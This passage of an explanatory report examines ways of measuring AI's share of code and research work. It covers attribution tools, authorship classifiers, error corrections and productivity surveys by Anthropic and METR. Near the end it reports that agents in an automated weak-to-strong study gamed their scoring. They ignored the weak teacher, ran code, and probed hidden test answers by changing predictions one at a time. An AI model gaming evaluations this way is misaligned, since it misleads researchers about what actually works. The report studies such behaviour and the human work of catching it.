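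In very busy codebases, some notes can also be lost because they collide as engineers upload them. Git AI found this happening at about 1,000 commits an hour. Anthropic's 30,000 merged changes a day average 1,250 an hour, so a company merging that many changes could reach this limit if most of them went into one codebase. Git AI now offers a separate storage system that avoids the collisions.

Errors that raise the AI share come mostly from counting discarded output and from lenient matching. oobo, a small attribution tool, has an especially lenient fallback. If it has no direct record for a commit, it credits every line to AI when it finds an agent session in the same codebase within five minutes of the commit. An engineer who asks an agent a question and then commits a morning's handwritten work could have the whole commit credited to AI.

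Which errors are larger depends on the team. At an AI company, researchers may use unreleased models and agents on remote machines, so missing records are probably the bigger problem for a strict line match. An acceptance count could still be too high there, because agents produce a lot of code that nobody keeps.

None of these systems attributes any lines to human instructions, so the share in the example would be 60% whether the engineer spent a morning specifying the test program or typed one vague sentence.

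Session logs contain the instructions given to the AI, and Git AI and Cursor can both link merged lines to the sessions that produced them. A team could use those links to sample merged code and count how many of the decisions behind it were made by people and how many by the AI.

### Who runs the logs and who can read them

The companies that supply these numbers often benefit when the numbers are high. Anthropic's documentation suggests using contribution metrics to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment) when deciding whether Claude Code is worth its price. Git AI began outside the large AI companies, but its *Track AI Code all the way to production* now announces that Git AI is part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) lists a September headline saying that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to help Codex "prove its ROI".

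A company's commercial interest in these counts does not make them wrong. Anthropic's 20% cutoff and 21-day window both reduce Claude's credit, and outsiders can inspect Git AI's code. That interest matters more when the company chooses which number to publicise, since accepted lines and marked pull requests usually look better than matched lines. Hivel also sells such measurements, and its *Code Telemetry FAQs* describes the product as a practical signal of AI use that is "not designed to prove authorship". Buyers who need evidence of authorship should ask for the matching rules and the raw line counts.

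More detailed logs also reveal more about the people who use the tools. Claude Code's dashboard ranks the top ten users and lets administrators export figures for everyone. Cursor's records can include an engineer's email address and the titles and summaries of their conversations with the agent. In a research team, those summaries may describe unpublished ideas or failed experiments.

Privacy settings reduce this exposure but also remove evidence. Cursor's privacy mode can omit file names, which makes it harder to separate research code from other code. Customers who have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data cannot use contribution metrics, so their dashboard shows accepted lines but no matches with merged code. The most secretive teams may therefore have only a count of accepted lines, which includes code that was later discarded.

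Git AI stores transcripts outside the codebase, and on its team platform only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. A team can limit access in a similar way by giving managers only group totals and using individual records only in a small audit. Without such limits, researchers who don't want a manager reading their prompts may switch to a chatbot in a browser, and the recorded share of AI-written code will then fall.

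## Estimating the AI work that carries no tag

When AI-written code reaches the codebase without a co-author tag or a tool log, the only evidence of its origin is the commit itself. An authorship classifier compares the commit with examples of known origin and scores how closely it resembles AI work. Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold and counts every commit above it as AI-written.

### Clues and training labels

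A classifier can use the style of the code (naming, indentation, comments), the size of the change, the wording of the commit message, and working patterns such as the number of commits in a pull request. Some habits are very distinctive. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 97% of pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent open with a commit called "Initial plan".

The classifier needs labeled examples to learn which clues matter. Many researchers label tagged commits as AI work and the rest as human, so the "human" group contains AI work that nobody tagged. In Ghaleb's data, 334 of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests (5%) mentioned an AI tool.

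In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues instead looked for code comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Hand checks of their filtering rules confirmed 88 of 100 AI labels and 95 of 100 rejections. But people who write such comments may use AI differently from people who don't.

Researchers can also make their own examples by taking code written before AI tools existed and asking a model to write a new version. They then know whether a person or a model wrote each example, but the AI versions don't come from real work.

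A classifier trained to recognise agents' commit messages may score much better on tagged commits than on the untagged ones the team wants to classify. When a tag is missing because a person committed the agent's work by hand, that person probably wrote the message too, so the message will contain little evidence of the agent's involvement.

### What 7.8 million commits showed

*Agent or Human?* is the most thorough test of this approach on individual commits. The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub codebases over three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants, after their arrival, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were widely available. The last period included about 170,000 commits from five agents, most of them from Claude Code, and 2.65 million that the researchers labelled human. They identified Claude Code's commits by its co-author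 tag and the other agents' commits by their accounts.

The researchers then removed the tags and other marks, and measured 39 features of the message, the file types, the size and shape of the change, and the code's style and vocabulary. The main classifier combined many small decision trees and used the 32 features that did not overlap too closely. Another classifier weighted the words in the message and the code by how distinctive they were. They tested both classifiers on codebases absent from the training data.

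The word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.859, and the main classifier reached 0.792. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.859, but agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so most of the commits it flagged were people's. At its chosen threshold, it had a recall of 49.7% (the share of agent commits it flagged) and a precision of 33.2% (the share of flagged commits that were agents'). Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The classifier would flag about 88, 29 from agents and 59 from people.

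Most of the evidence that distinguished Claude Code's commits from human ones came from the commit message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits in the same codebases. Without the message features, the main classifier's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. The AUC was 0.543, barely better than guessing, when the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same codebase, language and month. Researchers who commit an agent's code with a short message of their own, such as "fix loader", therefore remove most of the evidence.

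Using a stronger model as the judge made little difference. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 labelled examples, compared with 0.783 for the main classifier.

The researchers also left each agent out of the training data in turn, then tested whether the classifiers could tell its commits from people's:

| Agent left out of training | AUC, main classifier | AUC, word-based classifier |
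|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Google Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The last three rows are based on few commits (only 75 for Devin). At a threshold chosen using the other four agents, the main classifier detected only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. This result matters most for an AI company, because its researchers may use unreleased models that no public classifier has been trained on.

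Performance also changed over time. A classifier trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the next month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. The fall coincided with a drop in the share of Copilot commits that contained the "Initial plan" line and other traces of its usual workflow. A team using this classifier to track its AI share could have seen the estimate fall and recover while its Copilot use stayed the same.

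### AgenTag and unfamiliar agents

AgenTag classifies whole pull requests. Ghaleb used 33,580 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the 6,618 labelled human. The system turns each pull request into a list of numbers, chosen so that pull requests from the same agent get similar lists. The description and commit messages alone identified the agent almost as well as all the evidence combined, and the code added almost nothing.

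Ghaleb removed tags, links and tool names before measuring anything, because a credit line can be mistaken for a writing habit. Removing them cut the share of Copilot's commit messages that ran over several lines from 55% to 2%.

AgenTag's average AUC of 0.84 comes from a test on unseen agents. Ghaleb trained the system on four agents, held back the fifth, and measured how far each new pull request was from the average position of each known agent. A pull request far from all four probably came from an unknown agent. The AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 depending on which agent was held back. But every pull request in this test came from an agent, so the test doesn't measure whether AgenTag can tell an unfamiliar agent from a person. The AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code in *Agent or Human?* is a closer measure of that.

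Ghaleb reports most other results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

AgenTag separated known agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 when the sample contained equal numbers of both. It scored 0.81 when it was tested on new codebases and used only the pull request's title and description. Neither score shows what the precision would be where agents' pull requests are rare.

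When AgenTag identified which agent wrote a pull request, its F1 for Claude Code was only 0.56 with all the evidence and 0.45 with text alone, after tags and other marks were removed from the data. Putting the marks back raised the text-only score to 0.72, but changed the score for Codex by only 0.01. The data included just 458 Claude Code pull requests, which the dataset's creators had found by their tags, so the 0.72 partly measures how well AgenTag finds those same tags. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% across the same five agents, but a high overall score can hide a weak result for one of them.

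AgenTag found some untagged AI work. Of the "human" pull requests that it gave a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's, 39% mentioned an AI tool, compared with 5% of all "human" pull requests. Those mentions were not in the data AgenTag used to assign the scores.

### Correcting a total for known errors

A classifier that often mislabels single commits can still give a good estimate of the total amount of AI work if the team knows its false positive and false negative rates. Without those rates, the share it flags means little. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), lowering one detector's threshold by 20% made it flag more than 90% of the code in every repository.

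Sensitivity is the share of AI commits that the classifier flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of human commits that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged commits are a mixture of AI commits it caught and human commits it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

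$$\text{observed} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + \text{true} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1),$$

and solving for it gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, described in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

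Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%, and AI wrote 5% of a team's untagged commits. The classifier will flag

$$0.84 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 13.7\%$$

of them, nearly three times the true share. The correction recovers it:

$$\frac{0.137 + 0.90 - 1}{0.84 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.037}{0.74} = 5\%.$$

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used the same correction to estimate how much Python code on GitHub came from AI between 2019 and 2024. To train a classifier, they collected human-written functions, mostly from 2018, then had one model describe each function and another write a new function from the description. The classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on examples it had not seen. They applied it to 31 million functions and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of those from US contributors by December 2024, compared with 24.3% in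 Germany and 11.7% in China. The version published in *Science* (2026) gives 29% for the US.

The corrected US estimate was about 0% in 2020, as expected before capable AI coding tools were available, but this does not confirm the later figures. The error rates came from artificial examples by models such as GPT-4, in which each function was entirely human or entirely AI. If people edited much of the real AI code, the classifier probably missed more of it than the test suggested, and the true share was higher. The estimate also covers open-source Python only before Claude Code and similar agents came into wide use, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

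### When the error rates drift

The correction works only if the error rates still hold. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it needs unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application at hand. If the team keeps using 84% and 90% after the real rates have changed, a true share of 5% can come out as any of these:

| Actual error rates | Flagged | "Corrected" share |
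|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Specificity rises to 95% | 9.0% | −1.4% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 12.5% | 3.4% |

A negative share is at least an obvious warning, but an estimate of 11.4% looks plausible, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is wrong.

Both rates can easily change. *Agent or Human?* found that people's own commit messages have grown longer, which makes them look more like agents' and could lower specificity. A new agent with different habits could lower sensitivity. A loss of sensitivity matters more when AI writes most of the code. If the true share is 80% and sensitivity falls from 84% to 60%, a correction that still assumes 84% gives an estimate of 54%.

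The formula gives no estimate when a classifier flags AI and human commits at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero. The main classifier in *Agent or Human?* came close to this when Claude Code was missing from its training data. It flagged 0.5% of Claude Code's commits and about 0.4% of human commits, the second figure being calculated from the published precision.

A team should therefore measure the error rates on its own recent, untagged commits, using tool logs or answers collected soon after each commit from the person who made it. Code written before AI tools existed is certain to be human, but testing on it may overstate specificity because people now write differently. It also helps to measure the rates separately for different kinds of work, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did for web pages by language and length.

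The team may need to check hundreds of human commits to distinguish a small AI share from none. Suppose it checks 100 and the classifier wrongly flags 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. Using 87% instead lowers the corrected share in the example from 5% to 1.0%, and using 93% raises it to 8.7%.

### Single commits and edited code

This kind of correction cannot fix the result for a single commit. In the example with a true share of 5%, only 31% of the flagged commits came from AI (4.2 of every 13.7). If AI wrote 80% of the commits, 97% of the flagged ones would be AI work, but 42% of the unflagged ones would be too. A low score would then be weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

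Detection is even harder in files that mix human and AI code. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of detectors on code alone, without commit messages. The strongest existing detector reached an AUC of about 0.95 on files that AI had written from scratch, but only between 0.57 and 0.65 on files where AI had changed human code. Averaging over the whole file dilutes the signal from the AI passages, and a model editing someone's code tends to copy that person's naming and layout.

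Xu and colleagues tried to keep the evidence local. They trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human files, then compared the probability that each gave to every token (a word or part of a word):

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t).$$

Each probability depends on the preceding code, and a positive score means the token looks more like AI work. Methods based on this score did better on mixed files, but a version that judged single lines wrongly flagged 17% of lines in code from before 2022. At that rate, a 400-line file written by a person would have about 69 lines marked as AI. The token score also relied heavily on comments. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 47% of AI-involved files when comments were included and 21% when they were ignored. An engineer who rewrites an agent's comments may therefore hide much of the agent's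 work without changing the code.

*HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tests detectors on human-written Python files in which models have replaced some of the code. The better of two existing detectors reached an F1 of 0.56 when judging single lines. Xu and colleagues later reached 0.625 on the same test, but with an AUC of only 0.589. Such a tool cannot reliably divide a mixed commit between its human and AI authors, which the proportional text rule requires.

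*Agent or Human?* describes a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as likely AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits carried an agent's mark. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocomplete. A classifier's score might justify asking the contributor for session logs, but it could not settle who was right.

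## Asking researchers how much the AI did

A team can also ask its researchers to estimate how much of the work AI did or how much it helped. These self-reports can cover things that leave no trace in a codebase. A researcher may know whether the idea for an experiment came from a colleague or a chatbot, whether they read an agent's comparison of two designs before approving one, and what they would have worked on without AI.

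Session logs begin with the first prompt, so they can be misleading about where an idea came from. If a researcher pastes in a plan from another AI tool, a method like Anthropic's, which counts planning decisions, would probably attribute the plan to the researcher.

Self-reports are less useful for measuring amounts. Few people could say whether agents wrote 60% or 85% of last month's lines, and a tool log is usually more accurate. People also overlook small decisions that the AI made, as the travel planners in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Even careful answers about what they would have done without AI are guesses, because they can't observe it.

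### Four questions about the same week

Suppose a researcher finishes ten equally valuable pieces of work in a week. They used AI in eight of them and handed one over to it completely. AI wrote 900 of the week's 1,000 lines of code. Without AI, the researcher would have finished five of the ten.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| In what share of your work did you use AI? | 80% |
| What share of your work did you fully delegate to AI? | 10% |
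| What share of your code did AI write? | 90% |
| How much did you produce, compared with having no AI? | Twice as much |

All four answers are correct, and none implies any of the others. The delegated share comes closest to measuring the AI's autonomy. The output comparison includes AI help that left no code in the codebase.

An output comparison does imply a share, though not the AI-written share. If someone produces $k$ times as much with AI, the part of their output that would not exist without it is

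$$1 - \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{so for } k = 4: \quad 1 - \frac{1}{4} = 75\%.$$

Two researchers could both report a fourfold gain from AI even if it wrote very different shares of their code. One might direct agents all day and write none of the code. The other might write 70% of the code by hand and get the gain from agents that watch training runs and diagnose failures.

The 75% does not belong to AI alone, either. Without the researcher's instructions, the agents would have produced nothing. Under the Shapley method, which averages what each contributor adds, AI's credit would be half of that:

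$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 1)}{4} = 37.5\%.$$

When the fourfold figure is a median, the 75% may not describe the team's total output. Suppose three researchers would each produce one unit of work without AI, and they report that AI multiplies their output by 2, 4 and 10. The median is 4, but the team produces 16 units, and 13 of them (81%) would not exist without AI.

### Speed, value and extra colleagues

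Small changes in wording can change the answer a lot. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. On three other questions, about how much more value they were producing with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

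METR had expected speed to come out higher, because people take on different work once AI makes it cheap. In its example, someone spends 90% of the week working as before and 10% on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Their speed-up is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9.$$

Half a day on a website nobody needed could therefore produce a nearly fourfold speed-up, with hardly any effect on the research.

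The three value questions also produced inconsistent answers. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked what fraction of the value they could have delivered without it. A third asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR designed the first two so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers departed meaningfully from that relationship.

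Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related distinction for whole companies. "Serial labor acceleration" of 4 means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. "Parallel labor acceleration" of 4 means that it is as useful as having four times as many employees. Parallel acceleration is much less useful than serial acceleration of the same size, because some work has to happen in order and larger groups need more coordination. A survey that asks only about "productivity" leaves each respondent to choose between these meanings.

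### Use and delegation at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

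The gap between using AI and fully delegating work to it is the survey's most useful result for judging autonomy. The size of the gap is uncertain because respondents could interpret "fully delegate" differently. Some may have counted only work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a light review. Under the stricter interpretation, a feature that an agent built entirely doesn't count as fully delegated if a person reads the code afterwards, so the answers can understate how much the agent did alone.

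Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Combined with the 59%, that suggests

$$0.59 \times 0.27 \approx 16\%$$

of all their work was of this kind. A 50% productivity gain implies a larger share, since $1 - 1/1.5 \approx 33\%$. The two figures could still be consistent. The other 17 points might be ordinary work that people would have finished eventually, but not in the same period. Or respondents may simply have answered each question separately, without checking that the answers fitted together.

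Anthropic acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. About half the responses (68) came from posts in the company's Slack channels, where people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams. The answers were not anonymous, and every respondent worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the company's most capable models at the time and agents have since taken over much longer tasks.

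### The fourfold estimate of March 2026

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, when they had internal access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. For the method, Anthropic refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, its report on testing that model. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll.

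The condition about projects helps, because it should exclude work like the unnecessary website. But "output" could still mean lines of code, completed experiments or useful findings. Respondents may also have overlooked the condition. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they chose because AI is good at them.

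Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower". It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and METR's work shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds the overall claim plausible, and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

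Redwood Research is more sceptical. The Mythos Preview system card had published the fourfold figure with almost no information about the survey, and Redwood objected that readers could not tell what it meant. If it meant serial labor acceleration, the consequences would be large. In Redwood's rough model, speeding up researchers by a factor of $s$, with no extra computing power for experiments, speeds up research by $s^{0.55}$. Research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. A fourfold acceleration would therefore make AI progress

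$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.76$$

times as fast. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the acceleration is 1.55, and the same formula then gives about 1.18. The exponent is also a guess, but the comparison shows how much can depend on what 130 people understood by a question. AI progress would be 76% faster on one reading and 18% faster on the other.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their speed

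METR's 2025 trial is the clearest evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as restated in METR (2026).

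The developers believed that AI had made them faster. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had cut the time by roughly 20%. As speeds, they believed they were working at $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times their normal rate and were actually working at $1/1.19 = 0.84$ times. Their estimate was too high by a factor of about

$$\frac{1.25}{0.84} \approx 1.5.$$

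If Anthropic's researchers had overestimated by the same factor, their actual gain would have been about 2.7-fold instead of fourfold. This is only an illustration, because the people, the tools and the question were all different. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

The trial also shows why agreement between surveys is weak evidence. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR points out that this is close to what the trial's developers mistakenly believed at the time.

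### Why the follow-up trial gave no clear answer

The 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate for current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to shorten the work by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers, and 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones).

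METR regards even these results as unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers could not say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an agent was running.

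Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. The main question about current tools is therefore how large the speed-up is. This has become harder to measure by experiment, because the developers who gain the most are the least willing to work without their agents.

### Checking self-reports against transcripts

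METR (2026) used a cheaper method that does not require anyone to work without AI. It analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. It then used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

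METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become. The transcripts leave out the hours when people worked without Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours on coding tasks with a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings with none, gets

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 4 \times 1}{8} = 2.5$$

times as much done in the day. The transcripts also include optional work. One person had judged eight of their own pull requests, and 3.5 of them were work they would not have done without AI, representing about 47% of the estimated time by hand. If that person's measured saving was sixfold and the optional work was worth nothing, the saving on work they wanted anyway would be $6 \times 0.53 \approx 3.2$.

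METR also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the start of the next, how many times faster they had completed that day's Claude Code work than they would have without it. Every answer was below the judge's central estimate for that person. This doesn't show that people underestimate AI's help, because the judge's time estimates were longer than people's in most of the 34 cases METR used to check it, partly because its estimates assumed a general engineer and these staff were doing work they specialised in. METR's employees may also be unusually cautious. They reported the smallest gains of any group in the 2026 survey, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowledge of the 2025 trial.

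METR has since applied a similar method to about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which ran the analysis on its own servers, reports that newer models saved more time than older ones in early results. Claude's time estimates also correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers. This supports using the estimates to compare models more than to measure the time saved, because estimates that were all twice too long would correlate just as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the conversations came from users on consumer plans who had agreed to share their data, and that none came from business customers. The results may therefore be weak evidence about research teams at AI companies.

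### Which biases raise the answer and which lower it

| Source of error | AI's reported share of the work | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting time spent on prompts, waiting and corrections | Too high | Too high |
| Pride in one's own ideas | Too low | Probably little effect |
| Pressure to look like a keen user | Too high | Too high |
| Enthusiasts being more likely to answer | Too high | Too high |
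| Tasks attempted only because AI exists | Little effect, since AI did do them | Too high as a measure of value |

A researcher may remember asking an agent for an evaluation script and getting one, but forget the three failed attempts and the afternoon spent fixing the third. The agent then looks faster and more independent than it was. Pride has the opposite effect, leading researchers to understate the agent's contribution. If an agent suggests five experiments and the researcher runs one, that experiment may feel like the researcher's own idea a month later.

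The social pressure on people's answers depends on where they work. At an AI company, staff may want to look like skilled users of the product, especially when their names are on the answers. The Chinese journalists in Ye's account had a reason to want the opposite.

Who chooses to take part can also bias the results in either direction. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed for its 2026 survey, and those who had thought a lot about AI may have been the most likely to finish it. In its second trial, the keenest AI users did not take part, which lowered the measured speed-up.

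Researchers probably overestimate, on balance, how much AI speeds up their work. METR reviewed the seven people in its survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Surveys also tend to give higher estimates than experiments, although most of the experiments tested older tools.

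There is much less evidence about where ideas come from, but researchers may well make the opposite error and understate the AI's contribution to them. A company could then overstate how much AI speeds up its research while understating how much AI shapes it.

### Questions about one piece of work

Most of these errors are easier to limit when the question concerns one recent piece of work. The team should choose the piece at random from what the researcher finished or abandoned in the past few days. Left to choose for themselves, people will probably pick a memorable success. Five questions would cover most of what the logs miss:

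1. Where did the idea come from: you, a colleague, an AI tool, a mixture, or can't you say?
2. What did you reject or rewrite in the AI's work, and what did you approve without reading?
3. How many hours did you spend on this, including prompts, checking and repairs?
4. Would you have done it this month without AI? If so, how many hours would it have taken?
5. What would the project have lost if nobody had done it?

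A survey question about how much the AI did should include a "don't know" option, because people may well give an answer even when they have almost no evidence for it. Anthropic warns the outside researchers who use its analysis tool that Claude does this, judging every conversation if the question requires it, even when the conversation contains almost no evidence.

The team can separate optional tasks from the rest by asking researchers whether they would have done the work without AI. Suppose a researcher used AI to finish an evaluation in five hours instead of 15, and a dashboard in two hours instead of 40. Without AI, they would never have built the dashboard. Together, the two tasks give a speed-up of $55/7 \approx 7.9$. The evaluation alone gives 3, which better measures how much AI accelerated work the researcher already planned to do.

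METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, since they may be less biased than the people who did the work. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" than a representative sample, and would ideally have a third party run the survey. Both suggestions are better suited to estimating value than to finding out where an idea came from, which a manager may have no way of knowing.

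An outside organisation could also link researchers' answers to session logs without showing managers individual answers. It could then compare the hours researchers report with the activity in the logs, and estimate how inaccurate their memories are for the tools they use now.

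## Crediting experiment designs and results

A researcher hears a colleague suggest that a model might learn faster if trained on short documents before long ones. The researcher describes the idea to a coding agent in one sentence, and the agent writes all 300 lines of the experiment. Counting lines would credit AI with 100% of the work, although a person had the idea. If the researcher instead typed in a change that the agent proposed, counting lines would credit the researcher with the agent's idea.

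Code is even weaker evidence of who found a result. Suppose the graphs show that the new order works, but the researcher then notices that the short documents also contained fewer errors, which explains the entire gain. That is the project's most important finding, and the only trace of it in the codebase may be an unmerged branch.

### Six steps and the records they leave

A team can get further by splitting the project into steps and asking who did each one:

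| Step | Question to settle | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Who decided that this was worth studying? | Dated notes, minutes and messages from before the first prompt |
| Hypothesis | Who proposed the idea to test? | Dated notes, the first prompt, the agent's reply |
| Design | Who chose the data, the comparison and the measure of success? | Prompts, draft plans, rejected proposals |
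| Running | Who launched, repaired and stopped the runs? | Run logs |
| Analysis | Who worked out what the results meant? | Session logs, notebooks, comments on drafts |
| Choice of what to report | Who decided which results to publish, and when? | The full list of runs, compared with the paper |

The date of a note matters most for crediting the problem and the hypothesis. If the researcher's notes describe the short-documents experiment on Monday and the first prompt is from Tuesday, the idea did not come from that session. A note written on Wednesday, after the first prompt, is only another self-report.

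Rejected proposals are good evidence of human judgement, but teams often don't keep records of them. Suppose an agent suggests three comparisons, and the researcher rejects two because they compare models trained on different amounts of data. The rejection shows that the researcher shaped the design, even if the agent wrote every word of the final plan. If the researcher had approved all three within ten seconds, there would be much less evidence of their judgement.

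Run logs, like commits, may show the researcher's name even when an agent did the work. A team that wants to use the logs as evidence of who ran what should give its agents their own accounts.

### A study that agents ran, step by step

Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision is a good example because agents did most of the research and the people involved described their own part in detail. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. It stands in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

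Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each training method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

The upper limit is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the upper limit is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

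Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a dataset of chat preferences, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% on the same data after five days of work, which totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

| Step | What people did | What agents did | Main credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose the question, both models, the data and the score | Nothing | People |
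| Hypothesis | Gave each agent a vague starting direction | Proposed specific methods | Mostly agents |
| Design | Supplied tools and code for the older methods | Designed the experiments | Agents |
| Running | Built the workspaces and the scoring server | Wrote the code and ran it | Agents |
| Analysis | Looked for cheating and tested two methods on new data | Interpreted results and decided what to try next | Shared |
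| Choice of what to report | Disqualified entries and wrote the account | Shared findings with each other | People |

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concludes that the agents designed every experiment and that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." The table supports the claim about design, but "direction-setting" is too narrow a description of the human role, because people also had to work out which results were real.

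Several of the agents' results came from cheating. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also found hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. According to Wen and colleagues, none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Catching them added little or no code to the methods, but without that work a cheat could have been reported as the main result.

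A second run of the study provides a rare measurement of another human contribution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that worked without different starting directions. They soon settled on similar ideas, and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had, which means less than 69%. The agents with directions beat the researchers by 74 percentage points, so at least

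$$\frac{97 - 69}{97 - 23} = \frac{28}{74} \approx 38\%$$

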